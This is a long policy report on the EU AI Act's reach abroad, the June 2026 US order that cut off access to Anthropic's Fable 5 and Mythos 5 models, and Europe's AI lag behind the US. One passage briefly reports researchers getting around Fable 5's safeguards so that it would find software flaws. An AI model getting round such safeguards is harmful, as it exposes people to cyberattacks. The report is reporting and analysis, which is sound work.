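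The most widely reported evidence of a de facto effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. It found that 47% of the firms citing the AI Act in their public disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, but those firms made up only about 3% of the sample. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) also reports that only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those cited the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96 were outside the EU.

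Many of those 96 probably have to comply, since the Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. A Brussels effect would require the Act to change how a company treats customers outside the EU, and a mention in an annual report cannot establish that. The foundation says the effect is "not yet broad-based". It is also strongest in rich countries. American firms make up 35% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, and Swiss, British, Norwegian and other European firms make up about another quarter.

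However, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect* reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services. Bradford's fifth condition implies that companies will do this when separate regional versions of a product are cheap to make.

### The predictions of 2022

When the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used Bradford's conditions to forecast its influence abroad in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They expected parts of the law to have both de facto and de jure Brussels effects. They thought the de facto effect would be strongest for high-risk products that multinational companies sell in many countries, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional.

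Their main mechanism was one they called early forking. If a rule affects a basic feature of a product, the company has to develop a separate European version from the start and maintain both versions. Making a separate version is cheap if the rule affects only the last step of development.

| Prediction in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large American companies will apply high-risk rules outside Europe | Untested, because the duties start in December 2027 |
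| The EU will have high regulatory capacity | Doubtful so far, given late standards, few staff and slow governments |
| Rules may affect the models underlying many products, although the proposal did not class them as high-risk | The EU added duties for these models, and most leading American developers signed the code |
| Other countries will adopt some similar laws, especially close trading partners | Partly correct, but the copies are selective |
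| The United States is unlikely to make stricter rules than the EU | Correct for federal law; California has its own frontier rules |
| Labels for AI-generated content have a modest chance of spreading through companies' choices | Unclear; China brought labelling rules into force in 2025, before the EU's applied |

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about underlying models has been the most accurate so far. They noted that legislators might add requirements for these models, and those requirements have become the most important part of the Act for frontier developers. Their central forecast, about high-risk products, can't be tested yet because the EU has postponed the relevant rules. The delay may itself weaken the effect, since companies that see the EU postpone its rules once have less reason to redesign products early.

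### Which governments have copied the Act?

A law may resemble the AI Act because both draw on the OECD's AI principles, which governments have used since 2019. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* raises this possibility about South Korea and Japan, whose laws people often describe as influenced by Europe, though they avoid some of the EU's stricter requirements. Similar duties and penalties are better evidence of EU influence than similar wording.

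South Korea is the closest case. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, as Cooley (2026) notes, also applies to companies abroad. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the law concentrates on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, education, finance and employment, and requires foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Like the EU, South Korea uses a numerical threshold to define general-purpose AI. But its law does not require developers to have their models evaluated, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), whereas the EU's AI Office can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros.

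Vietnam passed its first standalone AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law* calls it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect" because it classifies systems by risk. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* also finds strong European and OECD influence, including a ban on manipulative AI, but describes Vietnam as borrowing the EU AI Act's structure and vocabulary selectively. Despite this borrowing, Vietnam has also signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

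There is less evidence of EU influence elsewhere. Brazil's bill sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. The Senate approved it in late 2024, but CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that industry pressure had already weakened some high-risk provisions. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*, the bill was still pending in May 2026, Canada's similar bill had died, and Japan had chosen a soft law.

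Two African bills from 2023 show how loose the resemblance to EU rules can be. The Nigerian bill requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but Okolo and Raji point out that it lacks the risk levels on which the European system is based. The Kenyan bill would license people who work with robotics and AI, an approach that draws little from European law. Newer drafts may go further. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts drafts from Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding on providers in its sample.

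That paper also gives the best overall measure. Sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The term "general-purpose AI" entered regulation through the AI Act, so Europe has had some success in spreading its vocabulary, but much less in getting other governments to place duties on the companies that build the models.

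Their caution is understandable, because a government without a frontier developer would have to enforce such duties against foreign companies without the leverage of the EU's market. It can also wait to see how the Act works. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasts the usual account with experimentalist governance, in which rule-makers try different approaches and revise them with experience. The EU amended its law before most of the high-risk duties applied, so other countries have good reason to treat it as a first attempt.

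### Who had a voice in the European rules?

Only the European Parliament and the member states voted on the AI Act. Foreign governments could lobby them and send comments, but had no formal role. In terms of inclusive governance, the law gives countries outside the EU neither membership nor a guaranteed voice, although some of their people may benefit from it.

The code of practice was more open. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill, and independent experts wrote the text. The experts were not all from the EU; Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, led one of the working groups. But like the attendance figures from the UN Dialogue in Geneva, the number of participants is weak evidence of influence, because a company with a team of lawyers can comment on every draft, while a university researcher in Dakar may manage only one.

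Companies that sign the code also keep a say in how it is applied. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently. At least eight of the 21 full signatories are American. The member states sit on a separate AI Board. An Advisory Forum brings in outside groups, and in November it elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. An American developer may therefore have more regular contact with the people who interpret the European rules than the government of Indonesia does.

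Technical standards matter because a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Following the code of practice gives no such presumption. CEN, one of the two bodies writing the standards, consists of the national standards organisations of 34 countries. Seven of these countries are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Serbia, but none are in Africa or Latin America. Countries are represented by their standards organisations, whose delegates often work for companies, rather than by foreign ministries. CEN can also adopt international standards, which lets organisations from China and India influence European standards indirectly.

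Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to spread, so they advised governments and companies elsewhere to take part in the European process while the rules could still be changed. Small governments would find this hard to do, and even if they managed it, they would have no vote.

### Unsuitable rules or free protection?

*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the EU uses access to its market to spread rules without giving the people they affect a democratic say. Such criticism also comes from outside Washington. Okolo and Raji cite researchers who worry that European rules do not fit the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. No African government voted on the EU AI Act, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) offers a framework, with evidence from four African countries,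 to help organisations outside the EU prepare for it.

Cost is part of the objection. The Commission estimated that the original proposal would add at most 6 to 10% to investment in a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. For a start-up in Lagos that spends €500,000 on medical software, that would add €30,000 to €85,000. A large American company can spread most of these costs over many more customers. If Nigeria copied the law, the start-up would face similar costs even without selling in Europe, and Nigeria would need inspectors to check compliance.

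Bradford replies that borrowing EU laws can save a government work. The laws are detailed and exist in many languages, so a country with few specialists can use them as a template. Its regulators can also use what the EU finds when it investigates a company.

Countries can also adapt the template. The African Union's AI strategy shares some language with the AI Act but divides risks differently, into environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. It covers electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, which matter a great deal to countries with a long history of pollution from mining and oil. The strategy is evidence that African governments can use European ideas without adopting European priorities. But it is not binding, so it is not yet evidence that they can enforce an adapted version.

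People outside Europe may also gain from the Act without their governments doing anything. If the AI Office makes a developer fix a model that helps users to attack hospitals, and the developer sells one version everywhere, a hospital in Accra is safer too, even though Ghana could not have forced the change alone. But people elsewhere benefit only from safeguards that developers build into the model itself. European rules on hiring software don't protect a job applicant in Ghana, and tests in European languages may miss a model's failures in Twi.

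The AI Office does not answer to people in Ghana. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU, and a harm confined to West Africa would give it much less reason to act. If the EU relaxes its rules to please Washington or its own companies, countries that rely on European enforcement lose protection without having taken part in the decision.

The EU is now pursuing treaties as well as relying on the Brussels effect. Bradford expects it to do this where market pressure does not reach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. After Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Such an agreement would give other governments a say, which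 the AI Act does not, but it would also need their consent, including that of the United States.

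## What does it cost to depend on a few countries for the best models?

The European Union can order a developer to take a model off the European market, but it cannot force the United States to let Europeans use one. In June 2026, people in every country lost access to two of the most capable models for almost three weeks because of a letter from the US Commerce Department.

### Nineteen days in June

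In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company first gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a select group of companies and agencies, so they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

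The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, on a Friday. In it, the department told Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control (a limit on what companies may supply to foreigners) aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

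The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could also get from China.

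On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations the government had approved, while talks about foreign partners continued. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes the letter ending the controls, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Foreign users of those future models are not part of that agreement.

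### Vetting before release

President Trump had signed an order on vetting new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before the letter. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web.

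The government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model while it was still working out the details. On 26 June OpenAI said that only a select group of government-approved customers would temporarily get GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Developers may refuse such a request, but after 12 June they all knew that the Commerce Department had another way to stop them.

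The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It makes no such provision for allies. A hospital in Portugal therefore depends on what an American company and American officials agree, without the government help intended for a rural hospital in Kansas.

### What people abroad lost

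The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also called the episode "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Britain and the EU both asked Washington for exemptions. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, cites reports that the administration would not grant Britain's request.

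The documented effects are mostly lost access and lost time. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June, arguing that the restriction had unlawfully disrupted its business because its developers in Canada lost access to the models. This is Legion's claim in a lawsuit, and the loss has not yet been measured.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait. At the start of June it was about to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access within days. But MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective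 access". ENISA seems to have lost access that it had been promised but had not yet received.

The June cut-off probably did less harm than a later one could. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. An order against a model that thousands of firms had built into their products would do far more damage. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, predicts serious harm to the European economy if its firms can no longer work without strong AI and a diplomatic conflict interrupts the supply. His prediction is plausible, but the June cut-off was too short and came too early to test it.

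The cost of an outage to a firm depends on how much of its work stops and how good its backup is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns €20,000 a day from a service that uses a foreign model. An 18-day outage costs it €360,000, or €72,000 if a backup keeps 80% of the service running. If such an outage happens once every five years, the backup saves an average of €57,600 a year, so it is worth buying at €40,000 a year but not at €80,000.

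A firm making that calculation looks only at its own losses. If every hospital and bank in a country relies on the same model, they all lose it on the same day and cannot take over each other's work. Governments therefore have reason to want more backup than firms would buy for themselves.

### Who has had access since

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos and about eleven weeks after approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The export controls ended on 30 June, so they cannot directly explain the wait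 for Mythos after that date, though Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the government.

European law may have helped. According to IAPP, Regnier had said in the spring that the Commission would make sure it got Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. The Commission has not said whether those powers made any difference. They would have been little help in June, because Anthropic could not have obeyed a European demand without breaking the American order.

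Even in September, ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, although similar American bodies had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Foreign testers can therefore lose access through a company's decision as well as a government's, and they then have to rely on what the developer or American officials tell them about the model.

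Countries without access to the best models still benefit when others use them for cyber defence. When an American company uses Mythos to fix flaws in a web browser, people in Nairobi and Lisbon get the fixes too. But it might be that nobody will look for flaws in a Kenyan power company's control software unless somebody there can use a comparable model.

The EU took months to get access to Mythos 5, despite its large market and legal powers over developers. Most governments have much less to bargain with. At their summit in June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced capabilities. Chatham House expects such talk to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

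### The power to switch a model off

American export rules affect AI models more immediately than they affect chips or machines. A European firm keeps the chips it has already bought, but a closed model runs on its developer's computers, so an order to that developer can end the service everywhere within hours.

Foreign governments had no chance to object beforehand. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (11:21 p.m. in Brussels). By the time the Commission commented, Europeans had been without the models for more than a day. They also could not judge whether the order was justified, because even the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

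There is a good case for letting one government act this quickly. If a model let unskilled criminals break into hospitals, each day it stayed online could harm people in dozens of countries. The government with authority over the developer can order it to withdraw the model, while the attacks could be over before other countries agreed on what to do. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The EU claims a similar power for its own market.

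But the need for speed is a better reason to stop a model than to sort its users by nationality. A criminal in Ohio can use a method of getting round safeguards as easily as one in Romania. The nationality rule makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign military intelligence, and The Jerusalem Post reports concern about China and Russia. Even then, urgency cannot explain why all the organisations approved two weeks later were American. The United States could have kept its power to act at once and still shown the evidence to allied security agencies within days, or set a date for the order to expire unless officials renewed it.

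Americans lost the models too, which probably helped to end the ban quickly, since American customers and their suppliers had reason to complain. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters would notice. SC Media UK reports that Fable 5 came back with a system for verifying nationality, although Anthropic's account of its return doesn't mention one.

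### What foreign users could turn to instead

Each of the main substitutes protects users against some kinds of interruption but not others.

| Substitute | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another American model | An order against one model or company | The same government can restrict it |
| An open-weight model on local computers | Withdrawal of a model already downloaded | It is usually months behind the frontier |
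| A local developer's model | Orders from a foreign government | The developer may be too far behind |
| An access agreement with the supplier's government | A cut-off without notice | That government may suspend it in an emergency |

Having two American suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. In June, switching to another American model would have solved most users' problem, but within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model.

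Open-weight models are the only substitute in the table that users can download in advance and keep. Their lag matters less for routine work than for the hardest tasks. Anthropic says several older models could find the flaws that had alarmed the government. But a downloaded copy becomes outdated, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing new ones. Running such a model for a whole economy also takes chips, most of which are in the United States.

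The best open-weight models are Chinese, which creates another risk. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open models. If Washington asked allies to do the same, it would control their access to both the American models they mainly use and the Chinese models they could fall back on.

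European researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own models or bargain for access to American ones. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run capable models itself because others can shut off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replies that Europe cannot compete with models such as Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. Geiping's assessment supports Röttger's doubts, as he says that the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity new competitors would need.

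A company cannot honour a contract if its government forbids it to. In the Surrey paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski therefore call for governments to negotiate guarantees with each other. Britain's failure to get an exemption in June suggests that even a close ally would find it hard to get a strong guarantee.

They also warn supplier states that unexplained restrictions push other countries to build their own costly versions. Europe funded Galileo and China built BeiDou because the United States could deny them access to its GPS satellites. Copying frontier AI would be harder in one respect. A navigation satellite works for years, but a model falls behind within months, so a country would have to keep paying for new ones.

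Woodward and Rogoyski recommend fixing basic security weaknesses as a cheaper defence against AI-assisted attacks for a country with little money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 per attempt. But the campaigns documented so far relied on unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Fixing those needs no frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a pound spent on it protects essential services better today than a pound spent on training an advanced AI.

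## How far behind is Europe in AI, and is regulation the reason?

Europe builds few of the best AI models, so it depends on American companies for them, and many politicians and executives blame European regulation. That claim is hard to judge without measuring the gap in each part of AI, because the EU matches the United States in some and is at a twentieth of the American level in others.

### Level in use, far behind in chips and money

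If technological leadership means using AI, the EU is not behind the United States. In its November 2026 tracker, EPIC puts generative AI use by individuals in the EU at 109% of the American level and adoption by businesses at 101%. The share of graduates with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics is 113% of the American share. The EU does much worse on research, equipment and money.

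| Measure | EU as a percentage of the US level | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI research papers per person | 79% | 2024 |
| Research and development (R&D) spending as a share of GDP | 66% | 2024 |
| Supercomputer capacity per person | 48% | 2026 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, per person | 31% | 2024 |
| Total data-centre capacity | 31% | 2025 |
| AI patents granted per person | 16% | 2023 |
| Large-scale AI models per person | at most 9% | 2025 |
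| AI chip compute per person | 5% | 2026 |
| Private investment in AI as a share of GDP | at least 5% | 2025 |

Millions of people can use a model that somebody else built, and any good university can produce research papers, but very few companies control the huge amount of money and equipment needed to build a frontier model. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). A few funding rounds for American frontier developers can therefore make European investment look low even if Europe's ordinary start-ups are doing well.

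Many of those start-ups begin well. *Europe*, a report by the technology investor Prosus, counts about 900 new AI companies with venture capital a year in Europe, roughly as many as in the United States. Early-stage funding is also similar, at $4 billion in Europe and $5 billion in the United States. But late-stage funding is nearly twelve times as large in the United States, at $141 billion compared with $12 billion in Europe. Of the AI companies that raise a first round of funding, 4.8% in the United States and 1.5% in Europe become "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion.

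Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. EPIC puts the density of AI talent in the EU at 34% of the American level, while Euronews (2026) reports that the EU has about 30% more AI professionals per person than the United States, so the two figures must cover different groups of people. Counts of data centres can also mislead. The Federal Reserve (2025) lists 484 in Britain and 379 in China in 2024, yet China has about eight times as much AI compute as Britain. EPIC compares total data-centre capacity (12 gigawatts in the EU and 39 in the United States), although it adjusts most of its other measures for population or GDP. Per person, EU capacity would be about 23% of the American level instead of 31%.

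The EU has about 27 large-scale models and the United States about 220, based on EPIC's figures. Other tallies include only one to three European models, probably because they are limited to the best-known or best-performing ones. Patent counts partly depend on how readily companies apply for patents. South Korea has more than three times as many AI patents per person as the United States, but it is not ahead in frontier models.

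Estimates of investment vary too. Chen (2026), in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会*, a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes Stanford figures for private AI investment in 2025 of $21 billion in Europe and $285.9 billion in the United States, which puts Europe's total at 7% of the American one. EPIC also lists an OECD count of venture capital that puts the EU at 12%. How the money is spent is also uncertain. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* finds that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 28% when only EU member states are counted. Most of the infrastructure investment in the wider count came from investors in one country funding companies in one other country.

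These problems make it unwise to conclude much from a difference like 9% versus 16%, but they are much too small to explain the gap in chips or late-stage funding.

### Mistral and the frontier

Building frontier models is the EU's weakest area of technological leadership. Its best-known developer, France's Mistral, publishes open-weight models, but Chen reports that they cannot compete with the leading Chinese ones in tests. This supports Jonas Geiping's low opinion of Mistral's recent progress.

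Mistral has also lost a customer that had good reason to prefer a European supplier. Ecosia, a Berlin company that makes a browser and search engine, works with public bodies such as the German environment ministry. In October 2026 it announced that it would replace Mistral's models with more capable open-weight ones. Its chief executive, Christian Kroll, said that Ecosia was disappointed with Mistral's quality, had run into repeated technical problems, and had needs that outgrew what Mistral could handle. One customer's experience is weak evidence about a model, but it is consistent with the test results.

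Mistral may be struggling partly because it has too few chips to train models and serve customers. But China has only about twice as much AI compute as the EU, for a much larger population, and Chinese companies make the two leading open-weight models. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* already described Alibaba's Qwen models as a favourite around the world. One difference is that American cloud companies own many of the chips in Europe, so those chips do not necessarily help European developers.

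Few observers expect Europe to catch up soon. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* says a frontier developer from outside the United States and China is unlikely to win a significant market share in the foreseeable future.

### How European law could widen the gap

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case against European regulation in his 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission. According to *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), he named the regulatory burden as one of the main causes of Europe's weakness, arguing that compliance diverts companies' money from research to documentation. Uncertainty about what a law will require can also do harm, because investors may wait or invest elsewhere.

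OpenAI has to follow the AI Act in Europe just as Mistral does, so the law can widen the gap only if it hurts European companies more than American ones.

European regulation probably burdens European companies more than American ones, at least while they are young. A start-up in Lyon usually looks for its first customers nearby, so it has to comply from the beginning. A start-up in Texas can grow at home and deal with European law once it can afford the lawyers. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs €500,000 a year, it would take 25% of the revenue of a company with sales of €2 million, but 0.25% for one that enters Europe with sales of €200 million.

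Some American companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its planned multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and Apple held back AI features on its devices, both citing regulation. Europeans had to wait for those products or do without them, but any effect on overall AI use must have been small or temporary, since use is now slightly higher in the EU than in the US.

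### Venture capital after the GDPR

The GDPR is the best test so far of whether digital regulation harms European companies. It has applied since May 2018, and the EU did not introduce a large spending programme alongside it that could hide the GDPR's effects.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. If the difference between the two regions changes at that point, the law is the likely cause, provided that no other change affected them differently at the same time. The paper's first version covered only July 2017 to September 2018 and found a 17.6% fall in weekly deals in the EU relative to the United States.

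The 2021 version of the study used data from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. EU companies did about as badly compared with the rest of the world.

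These falls are relative, so an American boom could produce them without any decline in Europe. If deals rose by 30% in the United States and stayed level in the EU, this method would show the EU falling by 23%. The similar result for the rest of the world and the larger fall among companies that rely on data make that explanation less likely. But the data end eleven months after the law took effect, so they cannot show whether the damage lasted.

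*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025), a later study by the same researchers and Mario Leccese, suggests that some of the effect faded. It examines 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 and separates American from European investors. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. There was no statistically significant fall among EU investors. The American withdrawal eased over time, and Americans began joining deals alongside European investors, who knew the local rules.

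The study estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. Over roughly the past decade, venture capital averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. The EU's GDP was about $16 trillion in 2018, so investing at the American rate would have taken another $80 billion a year. The estimated loss is about 2% of that gap. The long-term loss could be larger, because a start-up that never gets its first funding cannot become a large company ten years later. Even so, it would have to be many times larger to account for most of the gap.

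### A third of the apps

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's effects comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much, so the lost apps included ones that people would have wanted. Using an economic model, they estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

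They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, so it is hard to find apps that the law did not affect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was also removing large numbers of outdated and low-quality apps in 2018. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

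Google's purge of apps from its store is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps on Apple's store had also halved by late 2018, which Google's purge cannot explain.

Even if every figure in the study were right, it would not explain why Europe trails the United States. The apps came from all over the world, and American developers who served Europeans faced the same law. The study instead supports a more general worry that privacy rules can reduce the number of new products.

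### What is known about the AI Act itself

Researchers studying the AI Act have had little to measure, because enforcement against model developers began only months ago and most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

To look for an early effect of the Act, Tomić and Dragičević compared AI patent applications to the European Patent Office in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, with the average for 2016 to 2020. Applications rose by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world. Their conclusion that the Act did not suppress innovation is too strong, because much of the research behind a 2021 application took place before the proposal, and the Act did not become law until 2024. The figures are evidence only against a sudden collapse in applications when the Act was proposed. When Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a weighted mix of similar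 countries, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) studied AI in health care over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change in medical device approvals or new patents after the Act's announcement. The averages for EU and non-EU countries differed only in a set of OECD data. An effect is hard to detect in health care because medical devices already needed approval under older EU law and the Act's requirements for them do not yet apply.

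Neither study counts the people who decided not to found an AI company in Europe or who founded one elsewhere. Uncertainty about a future law would probably do the most harm by influencing those decisions.

### Which came first?

The gap between Europe and the United States is older than the laws that critics blame for it. Tomić and Dragičević find that the United States spent 0.82 percentage points more of its GDP on R&D than the EU in 2005, and 1.40 points more in 2023. The difference grew gradually, and its growth did not speed up when the EU adopted any of the laws they examined. In digital services, European companies' R&D spending stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010, eight years before the GDPR applied, to 2022.

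Draghi's own evidence covers fifty years, and the GDPR applied for only the last six of them. According to Encompass, he pointed out that over those fifty years nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion had started.

Investors could still have put their data centres outside Europe because they expected the AI Act to be strict. Legislators were already negotiating it when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and companies have bought most of the world's AI chips since then. But if the expectation of strict rules were the main reason for Europe's shortage of chips, rich countries without such a law should have many more of them.

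### Britain and Japan

Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act and has no equivalent law. Japan's AI law is meant to promote research and use (the law is listed as a source in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

EPIC reports 3,100 H100-equivalents per million people in the EU, which has 5.1% of the world's AI chip compute. Each percentage point of the world total is therefore about 274,000 H100-equivalents, so Britain's 1.2% is about 329,000, for 69 million people. The figures below for Japan and South Korea come from the same calculation.

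| Place | Share of world AI chip compute | H100-equivalents per million people | Percentage of the US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 58,000 | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 4,800 | 8% |
| Japan | 1.6% | 3,600 | 6% |
| European Union | 5.1% | 3,100 | 5% |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 2,100 | 4% |

Britain and Japan are much closer to the EU than to the United States in chips per person. Britain has about 50% more per person than the EU, but would need twelve times as many as it has now to match the United States. South Korea, which had no general AI law in force until January 2026, has fewer per person than the EU.

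Other measures do not favour Britain either. According to the Federal Reserve, Britain added 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, while the EU added 1.6, which is slightly more per person. Tomić and Dragičević found that AI patent applications had grown by 51% in Britain and 87% in the EU. *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge* (Chandler, 2026) reports an Oxford Economics forecast that private investment of every kind will have grown by 40% in the United States between 2021 and the end of 2027, but by an average of just under 12% in France, Germany, Italy and Britain.

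A country can evidently be far behind without an AI Act. But comparing the EU with Britain and Japan cannot show how much the Act has held the EU back. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, and its companies have to follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU. Britain and Japan also differ from the EU in size, electricity supply and ties to American companies, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the Act or make it seem to have one.

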